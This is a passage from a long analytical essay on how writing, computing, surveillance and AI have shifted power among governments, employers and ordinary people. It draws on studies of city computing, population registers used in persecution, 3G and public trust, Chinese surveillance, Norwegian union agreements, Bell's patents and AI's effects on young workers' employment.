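|---|---|---|
| City managers | Reports on every department's spending and workload | 27% |
| Planners and analysts | Skill in using the data | 27% |
| Mayors | Formal authority over the city's computers | 19% |
| Department heads | Data on their own operations | 18% |
| City councils | Formal authority over the city's computers | 5% |

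Councils lost influence in 20 per cent of cities and were the only group that lost more often than it gained. No group gained in most cities. Different groups' gains did not tend to occur in the same cities, as they would have if computing had helped all officials in some cities and none in others.

The gains in power from computing followed the existing structure of city government. Mayors tended to gain in cities with a strong mayor, and managers in cities where the council appointed a manager. In large cities, where departments had more independence, planners and departments gained power and managers lost it. A manager who already had the authority to question a department's spending could now do so with monthly figures, but the figures were less useful to a manager whom departments could ignore.

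The investigators visited at one point in time, so they had to reconstruct earlier changes from interviews. They also knew who ran each city when they judged who had gained power. The shifts were small, and any given kind of official regularly used the data banks on population and the local economy in only about a tenth of cities. Kraemer and Dutton identified the dominant group by the city's form of government and size, which did not depend on the computer. If they had identified it by who gained, the reinforcement theory would have been true by definition.

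They did not measure whether city governments gained power over residents. Kling and Kraemer came closer to answering this in *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (1981), where they concluded that local computing gave more choices to top administrators than to citizens.

### Finding people with a register

A government's files endanger residents most when it wants to find them. Suppose police want to arrest the members of a religious minority, who live at 1,000 of a city's 50,000 addresses. An officer who can check 50 addresses a day would need 1,000 days to check the whole city. With a register of residents' religions and addresses, the same officer could visit only the minority's homes and finish in 20 days.

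Someone still has to pick out the 1,000 entries. A clerk who reads ten cards a minute needs about 83 hours to go through the register, and a machine that sorts 400 punched cards a minute needs about two hours. The machine therefore saves roughly two weeks of one clerk's time, far less than the 980 days of police work that the register saves.

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, list ten documented cases in which officials misused population data in connection with major human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that invited such misuse. In several cases, officials used no machines. The US War Department took a census of the eastern Cherokee in 1835, three years before soldiers removed them. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, officials numbered Native American men in 1884 and made them wear brass tags. An officer looking for poachers could then pick out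 suspects from a line of men without asking their names.

The Netherlands completed a national population register before the German invasion of 1940. Its promoter, the statistician H. W. Methorst, had praised it for following each person "from cradle to grave". By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who then ran the registration office, had adapted the population register to create special registers of Jews and Roma. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

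These countries differed in many other ways, so a comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate there than Dutch Jews, though they presumably had fewer local friends to hide them. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. The refugees may also have been quicker to hide because they had already experienced Nazi rule.

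In Rwanda, local offices sent the capital monthly population reports and annual lists of residents, both classified by ethnicity. The organisers of the 1994 genocide used this information to plan killings, although historians have not yet established its role in detail.

The US Census Bureau helped the army intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. It supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to assist. The maps didn't include names, but soldiers could use them to decide which streets to search. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no definitive evidence that the bureau had also released names, but they later found it, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The Los Angeles Times (2007) describes an August 1943 request for a list of Japanese Americans in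 Washington, after a reported threat to President Roosevelt. According to Fordham University, the disclosure was legal because a wartime act had suspended the confidentiality of census data.

Seltzer and Anderson found that career ambition and professional zeal influenced the officials in the twentieth-century cases more than ideology did. They are cautious about legal safeguards, because governments can suspend them in a crisis. Not collecting the information is safer, and after the war the Dutch removed religion from both the census and the register. But minorities may need the same statistics to prove discrimination.

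### What the punched-card machines did

Historians agree that the German authorities used Hollerith machines to process census data, but disagree about whether the machines helped to find individual victims. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM's German subsidiary provided technology indispensable to the persecution. He also wrote that "the Holocaust would still have occurred without IBM" (quoted in Ginsburg, *Technology and Representation II*, 2006).

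In *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, a review of Black's book, the historian Saul Friedländer (2001) accepts part of Black's case. He writes that officials in Germany and the territories it annexed used the machines to identify Jews by ancestry, and that the resulting lists were probably the basis for deportations. By contrast, Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, argues that neither punched cards nor census work had a role in locating people. Some of the files were certainly manual. Ginsburg quotes the historian Michael Allen on a security police index of non-Germans, which clerks compiled by hand and marked with black tabs.

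The argument that the machines aided deportations is weaker outside Germany. Black attributed the difference in deportations between the Netherlands and France partly to a French official who never handed over lists of Jews. Friedländer objects that the authorities in France found foreign Jews much more successfully than French Jews, which they could not have done if they had depended on those lists.

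About three-quarters of the Jews killed had lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* explains that the Germans would not have found such machines in most of this region. They relied on paper records, information from neighbours and the fact that many Jews lived in mostly Jewish communities. In many places they ordered people to assemble. From 1942 the headquarters of the concentration camp system did use Hollerith machines to track living prisoners and their skills, so that it could send tailors, for example, where it wanted them.

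The evidence that registers and other lists helped the killers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that tabulating machines did.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Networks made it easier for governments' opponents to reach many people and to act together. The printer of a pamphlet had to sell hundreds of copies to cover his costs, but someone with a phone can send a video to thousands of people for almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would each join a protest only if they expected at least 200 others to come. If they cannot tell how many neighbours agree with them, they may all stay at home. Once 300 of them announce online that they are going, the rest have good reason to go too, though the police can read the same announcements.

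*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) measured how information affects public opinion. 3G was the first kind of mobile network on which people could easily browse the web and watch videos. The researchers combined maps of its spread with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared how opinions changed in regions that got 3G at different times.

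In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

Phone companies might have built networks first in places that were already turning against the government. To test for this, Guriev and colleagues used lightning as an instrumental variable, because frequent strikes cause power surges that make networks more expensive to run. The results were similar. 3G also had no effect on confidence in the local police, whose work people can observe without the internet.

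Confidence in the government fell only in countries that did not censor the internet. 3G also increased internet use in countries that did, so access alone was not enough, and people apparently had to be able to read independent news. People who live under censorship may also be less willing to criticise the government to an interviewer, which could explain some of the difference. Among countries with an uncensored internet, confidence fell more where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government.

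In Europe, 3G mobile internet reduced the governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Guriev and colleagues showed that 3G exposed real corruption, but they had no data to test how much false stories contributed. A fall in approval does not necessarily lead to a change of government, especially where voters cannot remove their rulers.

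### Surveillance in place of public spending

Dictators struggle to learn what people think, because people who fear punishment hide their views. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this ignorance benefits citizens. A ruler who cannot identify the few people likely to organise a revolt has to keep everyone else content with clinics, schools and other public goods, a strategy political scientists call co-optation.

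Suppose a district has 10,000 discontented people, of whom 100 are potential organisers. The ruler can keep the rest at home by spending 50 coins per person on public services such as clinics, or 500,000 for the whole group. He could instead detain the organisers for 1,000 coins each, or 100,000, but the police would first have to investigate all 10,000 people to find them. If each investigation costs 100 coins, finding and detaining the organisers costs 1.1 million, so the ruler chooses public services. If digital surveillance cuts the cost of an investigation to 5 coins, the total falls to 150,000 and he chooses arrests because they are now cheaper.

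Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures had completed the project's first phase by 2005. Spending on public security then rose by 11.6 per cent more in the counties in those prefectures than elsewhere. Allowing for each county's previous spending reduces the estimate to 3.6 per cent.

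A later phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. These places had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the new systems than in other counties.

These results fit the theory, but the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Security budgets may also have risen because the equipment was expensive to run, and the 40 prefectures that finished early may have had more ambitious police forces. The prisoner figures are better evidence of repression, though they are based on small numbers. By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but could not test either explanation.

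### Facial recognition after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what Chinese local governments bought after unrest. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this technology in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

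It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial recognition than in those whose agencies had bought less. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result does not simply reflect a more technologically advanced local government.

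The technology probably reduced unrest, but the new cameras and changes in policing may account for part of the decline. Fewer reported incidents also do not mean that people had fewer grievances.

Police contracts also helped the suppliers sell to commercial and foreign customers. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

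### Whether the early opening closed

Optimists called the internet a "liberation technology" around the time of the Arab uprisings of 2010–2012. Guriev and colleagues found that the effect of 3G on government approval stayed fairly stable from 2008 to 2017, which suggests that governments did not learn to control the internet everywhere after the uprisings. Access to 3G continued to lower approval in countries that left the internet uncensored, but it had no measurable effect in countries that censored it.

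Russia is a clearer case of a government restricting internet access it had previously allowed. Cordell (2020) described it as having tightly controlled traditional media and a comparatively free internet, the combination in which 3G harmed governments most. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram.

Cutting people off from the internet or social media can also provoke them. Egypt's government shut down the internet for several days in January 2011, and President Mubarak still lost power in February. In September 2025 Nepal blocked more than two dozen social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people already angry about corruption came out to protest, police killed some of them, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban. A shutdown affects shopkeepers and students as well as organisers, whereas targeted surveillance leaves most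 people's phones working.

Recent research on China suggests that surveillance tools differ in how they prevent protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, distinguishes visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves or move out of view, from algorithms that identify people so that officials can intervene. This distinction may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether surveillance suppresses protest. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people follow rules more carefully at first, but the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

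China's system also still needs many people. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributes the Communist Party's control more to its labour-intensive organisation than to facial recognition. That need may be decreasing. Beraja and colleagues found that security agencies with more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and that more of the recruits went into skilled desk jobs.

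## Institutions that decided who gained

A government that can watch people with fewer police may still depend on their taxes and work. That dependence gives people bargaining power, whatever tools the government has. A king who gets his income from a silver mine can ignore farmers he would have to consult if he relied on their taxes.

### Rulers who needed taxpayers

In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 31 polities, including Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley. They studied four of these at more than one date, for a total of 40 observations. Specialists answered the same mostly yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether leaders made decisions in a palace or a council house, and whether a crowd could gather in the main plaza. The answers add up to an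 autocracy score from 0 to 6, with up to 4 points for how concentrated power was and up to 2 for how little say ordinary people had.

The researchers then compared this score with external revenue, which they measured by how many of four sources a government had: royal estates, slave or forced labour, mines and similar resources, and long-distance trade routes. External revenue accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in autocracy scores. Population accounts for only 11 per cent, which fits poorly with the old assumption that large societies need strong rulers. The time since people in a region took up farming accounts for about 5 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance.

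Gary Feinman explains the likely mechanism in Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*. A state that taxes many farmers lightly has to keep them willing to pay, because they can move away, whereas a ruler with a mine has to pay only the few people who guard it. Feinman thinks such rulers more often ignore ordinary citizens than terrorise them. Classic Maya lords similarly controlled a river trade in jade, cacao and obsidian, and their monuments glorified individual kings. Teotihuacan, by contrast, seems to have relied on labour taxes, and archaeologists who tunnelled under its three largest pyramids found no king's tomb. But Teotihuacan left no written accounts, so the evidence about its revenue is indirect.

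The correlation does not show whether external revenue or autocracy came first. An autocrat can seize a trade route or enslave farmers because nobody can stop him. Feinman and colleagues count slave estates as external revenue, so part of the correlation may reflect autocrats using their power to gain such revenue. They also compared only two variables at a time, and seven of their 40 observations are of Rome at different dates.

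The study cannot test whether restricted literacy made governments more autocratic. The autocracy score already includes whether writing had a restricted audience, so a society where few people could read scores as more autocratic by definition.

### What a ruler would concede

An invented example shows why the source of revenue might matter. A ruler has an income of 100, including 80 from taxes that people must cooperate in paying. If they withhold half of those taxes, he loses 40, so he has reason to concede rights that would cost him less. If only 20 comes from such taxes and people withhold half, he loses 10 and can afford to refuse. In the table, people demand a council that would cost him 25 a year.

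| Ruler's position | Taxes that need cooperation | Share withheld | Loss | Does he concede the council? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on taxpayers | 80 | Half | 40 | Yes |
| Depends on taxpayers but has good records | 80 | A quarter | 20 | No |
| Has mines or estates | 20 | Half | 10 | No |
| Has mines or estates, and everyone refuses to pay | 20 | All | 20 | No |

In the second row, officials with a land register can find hidden grain, so people can withhold less. This is one way written records could have helped kings govern without councils, as Stasavage suggested. A tool that helps people act together raises the share they can withhold. But in the last row, even a complete refusal to pay is not enough.

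The example leaves out force. In 1525, German lords lived off peasants' dues and labour, yet they chose to fight the peasants, presumably because they expected to lose less from a war than from the end of serfdom. Southern planters needed enslaved workers to grow cotton, but those workers gained no rights from being needed because law and violence kept them from leaving. Black parents after 1900 had a little more influence because they could at least move away. People therefore benefit from being needed only if they can bear the consequences of refusing. Refusing is also safer for each household when many others refuse at once, which takes organisation.

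### The handloom weavers

Workers have the same difficulty with employers. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject the common view that higher productivity eventually raises wages by itself. They argue that wages rise only if a new technology increases the demand for workers, most reliably by creating new tasks for them, and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

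Productivity can rise while the demand for workers falls. For example, ten weavers in a workshop might make 100 yards of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add another 10. If the owner installs machines that do most of the weaving, the ten might make 150 yards, but an eleventh would add only 2. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 15, but the most the owner would pay for one more worker has fallen from the value of 10 yards to the value of 2.

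*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) examines the British cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms. Their average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, although cotton had become one of the country's largest industries. Factory workers' pay stayed at about 120 pence. The weavers' weak bargaining position resembles that of many clerks and human calculators, although the loom is not a cognitive tool.

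Weavers could do little to resist. The law prevented workers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had left another employer, and the government did not enforce the law against them. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers did better after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work while voting rights and trade unions expanded.

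Their own figures suggest that the power loom was not the main cause of the early fall in earnings. In 1820 Britain had 14,150 power looms and about 240,000 handloom weavers. The rates paid for handwoven cloth had been falling since about 1800, when hardly any factories wove cotton. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers grew by about 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. Competition from these newcomers probably reduced earnings before competition from machines did. An organised trade might have limited the number of newcomers.

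The timing of the recovery also fits poorly with the argument about political power. Most historians agree that real wages across the economy were rising steadily by the late 1830s, about three decades before the Reform Act of 1867 gave many urban workers the vote.

### Disputes over *Power and Progress*

In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that China and Bangladesh industrialised with later versions of the same textile machines and wages there rose quickly. He also finds the book's definition of power close to circular. Acemoglu and Johnson write that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. By that definition, whoever gets the loaf must have been the more powerful. Smith also doubts that societies can steer inventors towards machines that help workers. For instance, the book counts the telegraph among the technologies that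 created work, but the telegraph also replaced messengers.

In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell defends the book's account of power. He argues that some people can expect a better hearing than others because they have money, contacts or a large audience. Researchers can measure these advantages before anyone knows who will win a particular argument, so the claim is not circular. He cites a study of American judges who attended economics seminars paid for by right-wing foundations. These judges' later decisions changed, and so did those of judges who worked with them.

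Farrell's answer addresses the definition but not Smith's Asian examples. China has no independent trade unions, so its experience suggests that wages can rise without organised workers if factories need enough new people. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, puts more weight on bargaining power. It attributes the shift of American income towards high earners to policies such as leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and failing to protect workers who wanted to form unions. The two views are compatible if strong demand for labour can sometimes raise wages as a union would, and workers without a union lose more when that demand weakens.

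### Norwegian unions and the computer

In Norway, a union tried to gain influence over computers while employers were still choosing their systems. In 1970 the congress of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". The union then applied for public research money so that its members could learn as much about the new systems as their employers knew. Its adviser was Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped design the programming language Simula.

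*The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) recounts that the employers' organisation tried to move the project to a research institute it preferred, but the union refused. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975) describes the work as the first major research project that a Norwegian union had run without employers.

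Work started in January 1971 with local union branches at four companies. Nygaard soon feared that shop stewards would never read the researchers' reports. The team therefore stopped counting reports as results and instead counted anything the union did to increase its members' influence over computing at work. The team wrote a textbook, which the branches used to study their own workplaces. At the Kongsberg arms factory, for instance, the branch evaluated a new control system.

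In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production. Its workers asked Nygaard for help and won the right to be informed about the system and to take part in its design, introduction and use. Elgsaas and Hegna call this the world's first data agreement. The national confederations of unions and employers agreed on a general framework the next year. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then required every enterprise to inform workers about planning and control systems, train them to understand these systems and let them take part in the design.

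Nygaard told a seminar in New Zealand in 1980 that such agreements covered 90 per cent of Norwegian workplaces, according to the newspaper report *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*. He was not a neutral source, but the agreements did last. *The Basic Agreement of 1994*, the general agreement between the confederations LO and NHO, still listed one on computer-based systems.

The workers' gains are harder to establish. Elgsaas and Hegna write that computers arrived in Norwegian workplaces mostly without conflict, and they give much of the credit to the unions and the 1977 act. But Elgsaas had sat on the union project's steering committee. They also don't compare these workplaces with similar ones that had no agreement, or give figures on pay or jobs. The right to take part in designing a system also gave workers less power than a right to reject it would have.

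Norwegian unions were already strong when they negotiated these rights. *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* reports that just over half of the labour force belonged to a union in 1977. The governing Labour Party had close ties to the main confederation, and the member of parliament who led parliament's work on the act was a former shipbuilding union leader. Unions with fewer members and no friendly government might have won much less.

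### Opening Bell's patents

Owners also need political support. CEPR, an American research centre, criticises Acemoglu and Johnson for neglecting how much the winners rely on political power to secure their gains. With a patent, for example, a government gives the owner the right to exclude competitors and can later limit that right.

The US government forced the Bell System, the group of companies led by AT&T, to share its patents. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, which made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up, and the consent decree that settled the case in 1956 kept the group together. In return, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent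 of all those in force in the United States.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, a sign that the inventors had built on Bell's work. They compared these counts with citations of similar patents that Bell did not own. In the first five years, inventions that built on Bell's patents increased by 17 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Small firms had probably found it harder to negotiate licences, so they had more to gain when they no longer needed to.

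Inventions did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now legally use Bell's designs but had almost nobody to sell to. The version Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

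Inventors also needed to know how to use what the patents described. In 1952, while the lawsuit was still going on, AT&T began licensing its patents on the transistor, the electronic switch that later made small computers possible. It held symposia to teach other companies about the device. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) finds that the technology then spread much faster. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to start.

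Patent citations measure invention, not profits or power, so the study cannot show how much of the gain the start-ups kept. Intel itself later dominated the market for personal-computer processors.

### The four tools compared

The table draws evidence from very different places and periods. It does not support a ranking of the institutional factors, because with four tools and four factors almost any ranking would fit. Comparisons within the history of one tool are more informative, such as those between German cities with one printer and those with several, or between Bell's patents inside and outside telecommunications.

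| | Writing | Printing | Calculation | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the population | High for grain and labour, though records made evasion harder | High, but German lords could defeat a revolt | Merchants needed skilled partners; planters could force people to work | Employers needed fewer routine workers; most governments still needed taxpayers |
| Access to the skill | Narrow, often through palace or temple schools | Few could read, but many could listen | Wide in Italy, later elsewhere | Wide for using software, narrow for building large systems |
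| Competition among suppliers | Little where the palace trained and employed scribes | Strong in some German cities, weak in London before 1695 | Strong among arithmetic teachers, weak for Hollerith's early machines | Weak in telephone equipment, stronger in semiconductors |
| Organised users | Merchant families from Ashur | Reformers allied with city councils | Italian trading partnerships | Norwegian unions, online protesters |
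| Who gained first | Temples and palaces | Book buyers and the Church | Italian merchant-bankers | Large firms and officials who already had authority |
| Who gained later | Merchants, and much later the wider public | Secular rulers, merchants in ports, readers of German | Merchants across Europe, employers who divided up the work | Owners of leading firms, workers with complementary skills |
| Weakest evidence | Whether writing or religious rule strengthened the state | Whether presses themselves enriched the princes | Whether arithmetic made cities grow | How much of labour's lost share computers explain |

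In Song China, Korea and the Egyptian village of Deir el-Medina, easier access to books or writing did little to weaken those in power.

In all three places the state was the main employer of educated people and could decide which kind of learning to reward. Telephone makers after 1956 depended on Bell in a similar way. The patents were free, but Bell's own companies were still almost the only customers.

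## Who has gained from AI so far

AI has reached ordinary users much faster than writing, printing or written arithmetic did. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after the company released its chatbot, ChatGPT. In October 2026 Alphabet said that Google's rival app, Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added because many people use both apps, and a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

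Many people use AI at work, but often only occasionally. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of American employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent use it daily. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune published in December 2026. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

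Genre and Parpais (2026) report a much higher figure for France, where two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Their survey of some 7,000 firms left out smaller ones, which are the great majority of businesses. Use rose with firm size, from 64 per cent of firms with 20 to 49 employees to more than 80 per cent of those with at least 500. Only 31 per cent of the firms using generative AI had seen any gain in productivity so far.

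On the first question, who can use the tool, AI is much more open than cuneiform was. People don't need years of schooling to ask a chatbot a question, and no palace chooses who gets to learn. The supply of AI is much less open than its use.

### From the chip to the chatbot

When a tenant asks a chatbot to explain her lease, the application sends her text to a model made up of billions of numbers, called parameters. A developer set these parameters by training the model on huge amounts of text. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, perhaps in another country. The developer needed thousands of these chips to train the model and needs more to answer each day's questions.

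| Layer | Leading suppliers | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced | Google and Amazon design some of their own |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with many smaller firms | Large customers can split their work between suppliers or build their own |
| Frontier models, the most capable ones | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Rivals publish models that anyone can download |
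| Applications | ChatGPT and Gemini, with thousands of specialised products | Users can switch easily |

The clearest gains so far have gone to the owners of the first layer. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93 per cent coming from data centres, according to Xinhua. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Nvidia could hardly charge so far above its costs if it had close rivals.

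Owners of the model developers have gained mostly on paper. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, mentions OpenAI's plans to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, which would give the new investors about 2 per cent of the company. That valuation depends on future profits, whereas Nvidia's gains come from customers who have already paid.

Applications are easy to build, but a few of them have most of the audience. In an earlier announcement, when it had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80 per cent of the total. It also said they spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next largest app. Both claims can be true only if people spend almost no time on any app besides those two, so the figures are best treated as rough, and OpenAI has an interest in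 them. Gemini has also grown quickly since then.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Only OpenAI could use the model on further problems, although mathematicians everywhere could read the results.

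Anthropic acted more openly as a gatekeeper. In April 2026 it released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, so the restriction had a serious reason. Still, a private company chose who got a powerful tool first. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had exclusive access for about two months, which is short compared with the Stationers' monopoly but long enough to matter to anyone defending a computer network.

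### Models anyone can download

The main counterweight is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest American models, but American firms use them anyway. According to The Record, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise. Mistral, a French developer, released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October.

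Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, passed 85 per cent but cost ten times as much. For the same money, a customer could give Ergo ten tasks for every one given to Claude, which is a good bargain only if mistakes are easy to spot. Amazon chose the test, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two others, so the 20-point gap is not a reliable measure of the difference between open and closed models in general.

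Nobody can take back a downloaded model, just as nobody could take back the ten digits, but using the digits required only paper. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, some 60 times what an ordinary laptop has. Most users of a model that size will therefore rent space in a data centre, whose owner will probably have bought its chips from Nvidia. Open weights weaken model developers' control over supply but do little to weaken the control of data centre owners and chipmakers.

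*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds the same combination of wide use and concentrated production in personal computing, the internet and mobile phones. The essay argues by analogy and has no data of its own, but this combination is a fair description of AI in 2026.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The third question is whether employers still need the people who use the tool. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It
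divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups by 2026, and had grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three, which is the paper's headline figure. Older workers show no comparable gap.

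Employers did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base salaries hardly changed. The telephone dial, by contrast, hurt established operators more than young women just starting work. A company that leaves a vacancy unfilled avoids a dispute with its staff, and the person it would have hired probably never finds out. An agreement like the one at Viking-Askim, which gave workers a say in new computer systems, could do little for someone the company never hired.

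Two results suggest that AI is a cause of the fall in young people's employment. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in occupations where people used Claude more to do tasks for them. An increase of one standard deviation in this use was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent. There was no such fall in occupations where people used Claude more for help, and employment of workers over 40 in those occupations rose slightly. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

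Other results make the size of the effect doubtful:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Their employment of young people rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group up to mid-2020, and has fallen by about 30 since. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom.
- Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so the comparison partly sets office workers against manual workers. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9.
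- A national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points, and could have been zero, when the payroll data showed 13.

The adjustment for education may remove too much. AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so a job may be easy to automate precisely because it requires a degree. The national survey agrees closely with the payroll data on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The two differ most in education, health and public administration. The researchers call their results descriptive and make no causal claim. I am reasonably confident that junior hiring in American offices has fallen, but much less confident in the figure of 19 per cent for the whole country.

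### France, Sweden and Canada

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues counted hires and departures by linking administrative records to a survey of which firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This meant about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed jobs. But departures also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. Total employment followed much the same trend in firms that used AI intensively as in other firms.

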